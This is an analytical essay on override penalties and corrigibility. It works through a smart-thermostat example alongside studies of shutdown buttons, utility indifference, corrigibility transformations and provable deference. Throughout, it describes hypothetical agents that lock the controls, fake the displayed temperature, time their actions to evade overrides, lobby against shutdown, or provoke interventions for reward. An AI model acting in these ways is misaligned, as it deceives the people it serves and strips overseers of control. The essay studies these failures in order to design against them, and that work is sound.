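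A discount factor (γ) of zero removes the incentive for the lock, whose benefits all come later, but it also prevents the controller from preparing for anything. Suppose the controller makes a decision every ten minutes and needs an hour to warm the house. Heating before the occupant comes home loses 0.1 points for energy use and prevents an override that would lose one point. At γ = 0.9, a penalty six steps later has 53 per cent of its full weight, so heating early gains 0.43 points. At γ = 0.5, it has less than 2 per cent, which is too little to justify the energy use, so the controller doesn't heat the house before the occupant returns.

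A horizon of an hour or two can allow early heating without making the lock worthwhile. At γ = 0.9 with ten-minute steps, a penalty on the following evening has less than a millionth of its full weight, so the penalties the lock later avoids cannot make up for the point it wastes. But the controller would also neglect actions whose benefits take days to appear, such as drying a damp wall or warming a thick-walled house before a cold spell.

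Some ways of avoiding overrides take effect within the hour, such as showing a false temperature or exploiting the delay before people act. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a 2025 dissertation, proposes that people override when discomfort has accumulated rather than as soon as the temperature crosses a threshold. If so, a controller could let the room cool for 20 minutes, warm it just before the occupant would have got up to change the setting, and repeat this all evening. The occupant would often be cold but might never touch the dial.

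Long-term effects can also return if a manufacturer repeatedly selects controllers with low override rates, as they did when Krueger and colleagues selected among short-sighted agents. Suppose one thermostat in a thousand has learned by accident to lock its dial. Every three months, the manufacturer replaces all the software with copies from the fifth of homes with the fewest overrides. Over 90 evenings, a locked dial produces about four overrides and an unlocked one about 14, so nearly all the locking controllers are among those copied each time. Their share grows about fivefold per round, from 0.1 per cent to 62.5 per cent after four rounds, and after the fifth almost every customer has a thermostat that locks its dial.

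Energy companies have a reason to make this kind of selection. In demand response programmes, they adjust customers' thermostats to reduce electricity use when supply is tight. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which analyses about 5,000 US households, describes anticipating and reducing overrides as critical to the success of these programmes. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that up to 30 per cent of households override these adjustments, and notes that people forfeit their incentive payments when they do. A company that chose thermostats by their override rates could favour those with the lock without knowing that it existed.

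### Smaller penalties

A penalty can be smaller because it applies less often. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, penalise a simulated car only at the step when a person takes over:

r′ₜ = rₜ + r_pen if Δₜ = 1 and Δₜ₋₁ = 0, and r′ₜ = rₜ otherwise.

Here Δ is 1 while the person is driving and 0 while the car drives itself. Later steps of the takeover carry no penalty because the person, not the car, is responsible for them. The penalty r_pen is −10, the same as for a collision, while completing the drive earns +10.

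On a difficult left turn, the method matched its competitors' best final reward in fewer than 50 of the 400 training episodes. The competing methods that used human guidance also penalised interventions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. When Wu and colleagues removed one component at a time, they found that the penalty helped, but how the method chose which human actions to learn from again was crucial to its final performance.

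Penalising only the onset of an override greatly reduces the total penalty when the override lasts a long time. If an occupant's new setting stays in place for eight hours, a penalty of one point every 15 minutes would total 32 points, while an onset-only penalty would be one point. But in the original thermostat example, the controller already receives only one penalty for each turn of the dial, and locking the dial still increases its reward.

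Wu and colleagues offer a proof that their penalty does not change which policy is best. The proof assumes that the person's judgement is fixed and that she always intervenes when the next state would be unacceptable. They acknowledge that this is hard to maintain in practice, because people differ and their mental and physical condition varies.

The proof also has a gap. It relies on an established result that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, where s is the current state, s′ is the next one and Φ is a function of the state. Wu and colleagues set Φ to r_pen/γ in unacceptable states and to zero elsewhere, so entering an unacceptable state adds r_pen, as intended. Leaving that state should then add −r_pen/γ, a positive amount, but their penalty omits this term.

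With the refund, the thermostat would no longer benefit from using the lock. If it lost one point for an override at γ = 0.95 and got back 1/0.95, or about 1.05 points, at the next step, the discounted refund would cancel the penalty exactly. Preventing overrides would gain nothing, and the lock would be worth −1. The temporary loss could still help the controller learn faster if it had a separate reward for comfort. But if the penalty were its only reward, the refund would also remove any reason to heat the house better.

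Huang and colleagues also apply a cost only at the onset of an intervention, but vary it according to how far the car's action a differs in direction from the action h that replaces it:

C = 1 − (a · h)/(‖a‖‖h‖).

The penalty is 0 if the two combinations of steering and throttle point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. This gives the car more information than a fixed penalty, but an action that is much too weak receives no penalty if its direction is right. The penalty falls if the car drives better, but it would also fall if the car made it harder for people to intervene.

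The decaying penalty that Iavorskaia and colleagues use is much smaller. With λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and three penalised steps, one takeover reduces the robot's reward by 0.05 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) = 0.098 points. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt are penalised, so the total penalty is at most 0.196. The robot gets 10 points for success and loses 2 for failure. Ignoring discounting, a takeover increases the robot's expected total reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.098/12, or about 0.8 percentage points.

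That incentive to accept help comes from the task reward. The cap only limits how much the robot can gain by avoiding penalties. If N is the number of overrides and only the first K count, the penalty is

c × min(N, K).

Avoiding overrides can never save more than cK points, but fewer overrides never increase the penalty either. The direction of the incentive is unchanged.

Suppose the thermostat loses a point only for the first override each week, and turns on the lock just before a week begins. The expected discounted saving falls from 2.28 points to 1.30, which is still more than the one point deducted for the lock. Better heating also saves 1.30 points, but 1.14 points are deducted for the energy it uses. The net gain is now 0.30 points for the lock and 0.16 for better heating, so the lock still gains 0.14 points more.

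A cap of one penalised override every 30 evenings reduces the saving to 0.44 points. This removes the incentive to use the lock, but also the incentive to heat better. A cap also weakens the controller's incentive to keep the occupant comfortable once it has reached the limit. Under the weekly cap, if she overrides the thermostat on Monday, it can leave her cold until Sunday without further penalty.

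### Asking the occupant

An independent measure of comfort can remove the controller's incentive to use the lock without weakening its incentive to improve the heating. Suppose that on one randomly chosen evening in ten, the occupant reports on her phone whether she was uncomfortable and left the setting alone. Each "yes" deducts ten points from the controller's reward, so an uncomfortable evening without an override lowers the reward by one point on average, as much as an override does. The lock is then worth −1 to the controller, and better heating is worth 1.71.

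The questions have to come at times the controller cannot predict or choose. Otherwise it could heat the house properly only on evenings with a question. Missing answers also matter. If she ignores half the questions on uncomfortable evenings and the designer counts each missing answer as satisfaction, the average deduction halves and the lock is worth 0.14 points again.

Pathak and colleagues tested such questions in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts. They sent surveys to occupants' phones after thermostat changes and at random times when people were at home. The random surveys covered times when people were comfortable, or not uncomfortable enough to change the thermostat. The researchers designed the surveys to take less than ten seconds and sent at most eight a week, with none between 10 pm and 7 am. This avoids disturbing people's sleep, but if a controller let the bedroom cool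 overnight, occupants would not receive a survey until morning.

The answers also show why a designer should not treat everything people do as a sign of being hot or cold. Of 528 responses, 220 gave a reason for an action, such as using the thermostat, opening a window or changing clothes. In 47 per cent of these, the reason was at least partly unrelated to temperature. One person wrote only "Wife", and another "Others in the household would complain". Someone who leaves the thermostat alone to avoid complaints may still be cold, and can say so if asked directly.

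BrainBox AI objects that people tire of surveys and start to rush or skip them. Sensors require less effort, and a separate thermometer can reveal that the thermostat's display is wrong. But a thermometer measures temperature rather than comfort, and a controller rewarded for the thermometer's readings might learn to heat only the corner where the thermometer hangs. Occasionally asking people whether they are comfortable would help to detect this.

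A manufacturer could also keep the answers out of training and use them only to decide which software to release. An individual controller would then gain nothing by influencing the answers. Its lock would still earn it as much reward, but the manufacturer could use the answers to avoid copying the lock into every home.

### A dial beyond the controller's reach

A designer can prevent the controller from using the lock by wiring a mechanical dial directly to the boiler, so that no software can disable the dial or undo a change made with it. The occupant can then always make a change that takes effect, but a false display can still keep her from noticing that she needs to.

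A more reliable dial can increase the gain from deceiving her. If she would otherwise override every unwelcome setting, a false display that leads her to override only 20 per cent of them saves the controller 0.16 points an evening, compared with 0.12 in the original example. The designer could put a thermometer next to the dial to expose the false display, but the controller could still discourage her by exaggerating the price of extra heat.

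## Objectives that leave the agent no reason to resist overrides

Replacing the penalty with a bonus would remove the motive for such tactics, but it would give the agent a reason to provoke overrides. If the thermostat gained a point for each override, it would not use the keypad lock, because locking the dial would lose it 3.28 points. But it could also make the temperature unwelcome every evening instead of one evening in five. Overrides would then rise from 16 to 80 per hundred evenings, which would gain the thermostat 0.64 points an evening, or 12.16 points in total from the next evening onwards.

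Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends a bonus for shutdown and proposes building AI systems whose goal is to be shut down. A system that could reach its own off-button would press it, and one that worked out how to escape human control would shut down instead of harming anyone. Goldstein accepts that such a system has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that the problem is not so serious. This argument is weaker for overrides, because a system can collect a bonus for shutdown only once, whereas the thermostat can collect its bonus every evening, but only if the occupant turns the dial.

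### Conditions for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues analysed this problem for an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted to combine two utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes. One scores the agent's normal task and the other rewards shutting down. The combined function should meet five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
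3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

Their informal definition of corrigibility also requires the agent to repair a broken safety measure, or at least to report it.

Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some of its score to prevent shutdown if the score for shutting down is too low, and to cause shutdown if that score is too high. Suppose an agent earns 10 points if nobody presses the shutdown button, and people press it one time in five. By giving up half a point of its normal score, the agent can either talk them out of pressing it or raise the chance of a press to three in five. The agent gains by talking them out of it if shutting down is worth less than 7.5 points, and by provoking them if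 it is worth more than 10.5. As the number of points the agent must give up approaches zero, both limits approach 10, until only a shutdown value of exactly 10 is safe. A designer who set the value at 10 and then added an override penalty of 3 points would reduce it to 7 and bring back the incentive to prevent shutdown.

A designer could instead penalise both manipulation and blocking the button. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent would still want to avoid correction and would look for methods that the designer's definition of manipulation missed. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. For a thermostat with ten possible actions, a list of forbidden ones might be enough. Their argument is stronger for systems that can find options their designers never considered.

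### Indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to make the two outcomes equal without knowing in advance what the agent values. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity. An AI that cared about the explosion would try to take control of the detonator. To prevent this, Armstrong adjusts its utility whenever the event occurs:

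new utility = old utility − U(event) + U(no event).

Each U is the utility the agent expects after a given history, with or without the event. The adjustment makes the two expectations equal, so the agent gains nothing by changing the event's probability.

For the thermostat, the event is an override. Let V be the value of all later evenings, which is the same whether or not the occupant overrides tonight. With a penalty of one point, an override is worth −1 + γV and an evening without one is worth 0 + γV. The compensation is therefore

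(0 + γV) − (−1 + γV) = 1.

The thermostat loses a point for the override and immediately gets it back. If the occupant's warmer setting also used energy worth 0.3 points, the compensation would be 1.3 points. The lock is then worth −1, as it would be with the refund that Wu and colleagues' penalty lacks. However, better heating gains the thermostat nothing unless it has a separate measure of comfort.

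The thermostat also has no reason to keep the dial working. Suppose the dial's battery is running low, and the thermostat could turn on a warning light whose energy use would lower its reward by 0.01 points. Its expected return is the same whether or not the dial works, so it leaves the light off. If cutting power to the dial would save 0.01 points, it would cut the power. Indifference removes the incentive to disable the dial to prevent overrides, but it gives the thermostat no incentive to maintain the dial or to avoid damaging it when the damage saves energy.

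Another weakness is that the compensation depends on the agent's own estimates. If the thermostat overestimates the value of an evening without an override by 3 points, every override earns it 3 points, so it has a reason to provoke them. An agent that can alter its own beliefs has a reason to create such errors. The formula also subtracts the value of the outcome after an override, so the agent gains by underestimating that value. The wiki article *utility indifference*, on the forum LessWrong, calls one version of the method flawed and cites the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

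Armstrong recommended applying the method to an event such as a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent cannot change. If the agent works out that an event is impossible, the formula can require dividing zero by zero. He also warned that an AI that can rewrite itself would require great care. Later work extended the idea to agents that acquire new goals. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent's current values motivate it to manipulate the process that selects its future values, and gives an example of an indifferent agent that avoids this.

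### Lobbying against a button

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) tested indifference on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent can build ten cars in each step, earning 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At the end of the sixth step, people decide that they no longer want petrol cars and press a button. From then on, the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car it builds. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. It can predict the consequences of every action perfectly in the simulation, so it doesn't learn by trial and error.

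Holtman varied the agent's lobbying power, the number of steps that one round of lobbying moves the press. At a power of 0.5, the agent lobbied in each of the first eleven steps and delayed the press until the end of the twelfth. At a power of 1, it delayed the press until the factory's last step. The agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2 points, for each round of lobbying, while an extra step of petrol production earns up to 10 points more than a step of electric production.

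When the reward for electric cars after the press was changed, the direction of the agent's incentive again depended on the size of the reward. At 1.5 points per car, the agent still lobbied for a later press, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one, and at exactly 2 it did not lobby. A designer would have to find this value before starting the agent, because if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby to influence their choice.

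Holtman's correction calculates the balance automatically. When people press the button, the agent receives

f = V(normal reward) − V(reward after the press),

where each V is the value the agent could obtain from that moment on by pursuing the reward function in brackets. With 19 steps left and a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to about 86 points. In the simulations with this correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the powers tested, from 0.2 to 5. It built petrol cars for six steps and switched to electric ones after the press.

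The corrected agent behaved almost as though nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and list it among the aims of such methods. In the car factory, this led the agent to upgrade its petrol production line in the sixth step, just before the button press, and it never used the upgrade.

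In another test, electric car production would be disabled at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car. The uncorrected agent gave up the car, but the corrected agent did not, and its factory built nothing after step 10. Like the thermostat with the failing battery, the corrected agent had no reason to maintain something it would need only after people intervened.

Holtman fixed this by subtracting 10,000 points in any state from which the agent could not earn at least 5 points after a press. The agent then protected the electric production line. The deduction does not depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. But the designer has to specify what the agent must preserve. Holtman points out that the agent would still have no reason to make a petrol engine factory stoppable, because the reward after the press counts only complete cars.

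Holtman's correction does not cancel a separate incentive to disable the button if that incentive is part of the normal reward, and an override penalty can create such an incentive. In one simulation, disabling the button changed car production during the same step. The agent was willing to disable it when this increased production by 1 per cent, but not when it reduced production by 1 per cent. Similarly, if disabling the button meant making one fewer petrol car, a loss of 2 points, a penalty of 3 points for an imminent press would make disabling it worthwhile. Armstrong's formula would cancel this penalty because it compares what happens with and without the press.

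Holtman's answer is to make the button hard to disable. For example, people could regularly send the agent a signed permission to continue, and the agent would treat a missing message as a press of the button. The agent could then disable the button only by forging the signature or attacking the centre that sends the messages. This is sensible, but it protects people only while the agent would lose more reward by attacking than by accepting the penalty.

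### An agent that could refuse an update

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a less obvious approach by giving the agent a free way to refuse. An update here means a change to the agent's goal, including shutdown, that people send through an approved channel. The transformation has four steps:

1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject any update that arrives. Rejecting costs nothing.
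2. The agent estimates how much reward each action would eventually earn under its original goal if it rejected updates.
3. That estimate becomes the immediate reward for the action, whether the agent accepts or rejects updates. The discount factor is now zero, so nothing later counts separately.
4. The agent gets a small bonus, δ, for choosing to accept.

In symbols, the new reward for action a is

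R(s, a) = Q(s, a with updates rejected) + δ if the agent accepts updates.

Suppose a robot's task is worth 10 points, and people will certainly shut it down before it finishes unless it unplugs the switch or rejects the shutdown. The robot loses 1 point if it unplugs the switch, and δ is 0.5.

| What the robot does | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task and rejects updates | 10 | 10 |
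| Does the task and accepts updates | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplugs the switch and rejects updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplugs the switch and accepts updates | 9 | 9.5 |

Unplugging the switch is a waste because the robot could reject the update without that effort. Rejecting the update would forfeit the bonus, so the robot does the task and accepts shutdown. It receives the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. It also receives its reward before the action takes effect, so it can't benefit from using the action to change its own beliefs.

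Hudson tested the method on two small grids. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles on the way to its goal, each with a 90 per cent chance of sending a shutdown command. Only one tile's commands were legitimate, and the agent could disable either tile by pressing a button. After training with the transformation, the agent accepted legitimate shutdown in 89 per cent of runs, almost as often as the tile sent the command. An ordinary agent did so in 6 per cent of runs, and an agent given a large reward for being shut down did so in 9 per cent. Taking away the agent's ability to reject shutdown encouraged sabotage. An agent trained without that ability disabled the legitimate tile in 62 per cent of runs.

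In the second experiment, the agent collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted the update 98 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an ordinary agent. An agent given a large reward for being updated accepted it 96 per cent of the time, but Hudson reports that this agent often ignored a ripe fruit beside it to look for a supervised one.

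Hudson argues that the agent can safely be given a working means of refusal, because the bonus is added to the same estimate whether it accepts or rejects, so accepting scores higher even when the estimate is wrong. This is a good argument for an agent that maximises the transformed reward, but it has not yet been tested on large language models. The method also assumes that interfering with the approved channel always lowers the agent's reward, since the agent otherwise has no strict reason to avoid sabotage. The proof that the agent performs its task as well as before assumes that the rest of the world does not react to which goal the agent has.

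The effect of an override penalty depends on when the thermostat incurs it. Suppose we treat a turn of the dial as an update that the thermostat can reject, and it loses a point only when the new setting takes effect. Rejecting the setting then avoids the penalty, so the estimate in step 2 contains no penalties. The lock is therefore worth −1, and the thermostat accepts the occupant's changes. As with Armstrong's compensation, the thermostat has no reason to heat better.

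If the thermostat instead loses the point whenever she turns the dial, rejecting the change doesn't help. The estimate includes every future penalty, and the lock is again worth 1.28 points. The thermostat locks the dial and then accepts the few changes that get through. It would still meet Hudson's formal definition of corrigibility, which requires the agent to choose the same actions whether or not updates would change its goal. This thermostat locks the dial in both cases, because the penalty comes from the turn of the dial and not from the change that follows.

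### Keeping the person vigilant

Hudson acknowledges that the transformation only makes the agent obey. It does not ensure that people know when to intervene, or that intervening is safe. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define all three requirements for an agent that a person can ask to shut down:

- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the person asks.
- *Vigilance*: the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can observe and what the agent will really do, letting it continue is worse on average than stopping it.
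- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the person below a neutral level of wellbeing.

An agent that meets these requirements is *shutdown instructable*. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is never harmful on average. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent complies. The result is therefore at least as good as shutdown, and caution ensures that shutdown is not harmful.

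These definitions cover several ways the thermostat can limit its occupant's control. A thermostat that undoes her changes is disobedient. One that shows a false temperature, or makes her give up on the dial, fails to preserve her vigilance. One that lets the pipes get so cold that switching it off would burst them has made itself indispensable, which violates caution.

Carey and Everitt also explain why it isn't enough for an agent to know what somebody wants. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's request and then does the opposite of what she asks. It still stops when she would want it to, because it can work out her real preference from the distorted request. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, it would fail her. They prove that the agent's obedience and the person's vigilance are together equivalent to *non-obstruction*, which means that the agent still does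 at least as well as shutdown after the person changes her mind, provided the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

Carey and Everitt use the definitions to assess *causal indifference*, which solves the maintenance problem. It makes an agent plan for both a shutdown request and no request, giving each a weight that the agent's actions cannot change. A thermostat built this way would keep the link between the dial and the boiler working, because it plans for evenings on which the occupant uses the dial. An override penalty would not affect its choices, since the thermostat would treat the number of overrides as fixed. But it might still mislead the occupant for some unrelated benefit. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent earns a little extra reward by manipulating a person and then faithfully follows the person's distorted instruction.

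Their own algorithm maximises the task reward only among policies that satisfy all three requirements. An override penalty could be useful here. The requirements would rule out the lock however large the penalty was, but the thermostat could still reduce its penalties by heating better. If the occupant overrode every unwelcome setting, better heating would save 0.15 points an evening and use 0.06 points of energy, for a total gain of 1.71 points.

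Vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person. If the designer could specify that, the agent could simply pursue it, and instructions would be much less useful. Carey and Everitt accept this objection, and present their definitions as a target for methods that don't require full knowledge of a person's values. An agent could explain the consequences of its plans, or other AI systems could debate them. Methods that favour small or reversible effects could help with caution. The target is still strict. The occupant in the thermostat example ignores one unwelcome setting in five, so the thermostat would fail the vigilance requirement even if it never touched the lock.

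### Ranking deference above the task

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, builds several safety requirements into the agent's objective in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The objective is a weighted sum of five scores, in order of priority:

1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for human approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a deduction for changing the predicted chance that the off switch will work.
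3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a deduction of up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. *Task reward*: a value between −B and B.

The ranking is lexicographic, like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. To get this effect from a sum, the weights α₁ to α₅ must be far enough apart. For deference, the condition is

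2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅.

The left side is what the agent gains by waiting instead of acting, and the right side is the most it could lose in truthfulness, low impact and task reward. With B = 10 and weights of 150, 80, 70, 60 and 1, the agent gains 300 points by waiting and can lose at most 220, so no task reward is large enough to make it act without approval.

Nayebi's main theorem covers a single round of the off-switch game in which the human and the agent may each know things the other doesn't. Under the weight conditions, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch as likely to work as before, sends only true messages and minimises its impact. Within those limits, the policy earns as much task reward as it can.

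Always asking would also stop being a disadvantage in the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, because Nayebi's version lets the assistant send messages. If the assistant truthfully told the user which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would be 2 points, compared with 1.75 for an assistant that sometimes acts without asking.

A second theorem allows for errors in learning and planning. The probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

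(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error).

Each Δ is the margin by which the weights satisfy one of three conditions. If the smallest possible impact deduction is 0.5, the weights above give margins of 80, 60 and 10. With both errors at 0.1, the limit is about 6.5 per cent. Errors that small are hard to achieve, because the model error is the largest mistake the agent could make in any situation, and the objective's values run into the hundreds.

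The guarantee for repeated decisions can apply only if the discount factor is below 0.1. It requires every margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅, but the low-impact margin cannot be larger than α₄, and the other conditions make M more than 4.5 times α₄. The theorem therefore does not cover a thermostat with a discount factor of 0.95, which has a reason to use the lock. The guarantee also weakens with each additional round, because the upper bound on the probability of failure grows more than tenfold.

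Nayebi also shows that if an attacker has replaced the agent's objective, no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. An agent could, for example, run an arbitrary program and disable its off switch if the program finishes. Predicting whether this agent will misbehave means predicting whether the program will finish, which is the halting problem, and no general method can solve it. This does not prevent engineers from verifying a particular thermostat with simple software. Nayebi also proves that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, and that the check can show whether the agent is safe without exposing its internal details.

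In a single decision, this design works well with an override penalty if the penalty is part of the task reward and the designer includes it when calculating B. Suppose the lock reduces the chance that an override works from 80 to 20 per cent. The thermostat gains 1.28 points of task reward but loses 0.6 × 80 = 48 points for switch access. It still gains 1.14 points from better heating, so the penalty can teach it what the occupant likes without making the lock worthwhile. An unlimited penalty would be dangerous because it could become too large for the weights to offset.

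The ranking gives less protection against an agent that discourages overrides. A thermostat could beep for a minute each time someone changed the setting and announce the price of the extra heat. The dial would still work and the messages would be true, so only the low-impact score could count against this behaviour, and only if the designer had included a goal that the beeping affected. Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits people on average assumes that they are vigilant. An override penalty gives the agent a reason to wear down that vigilance, which Carey and Everitt require the agent to preserve.
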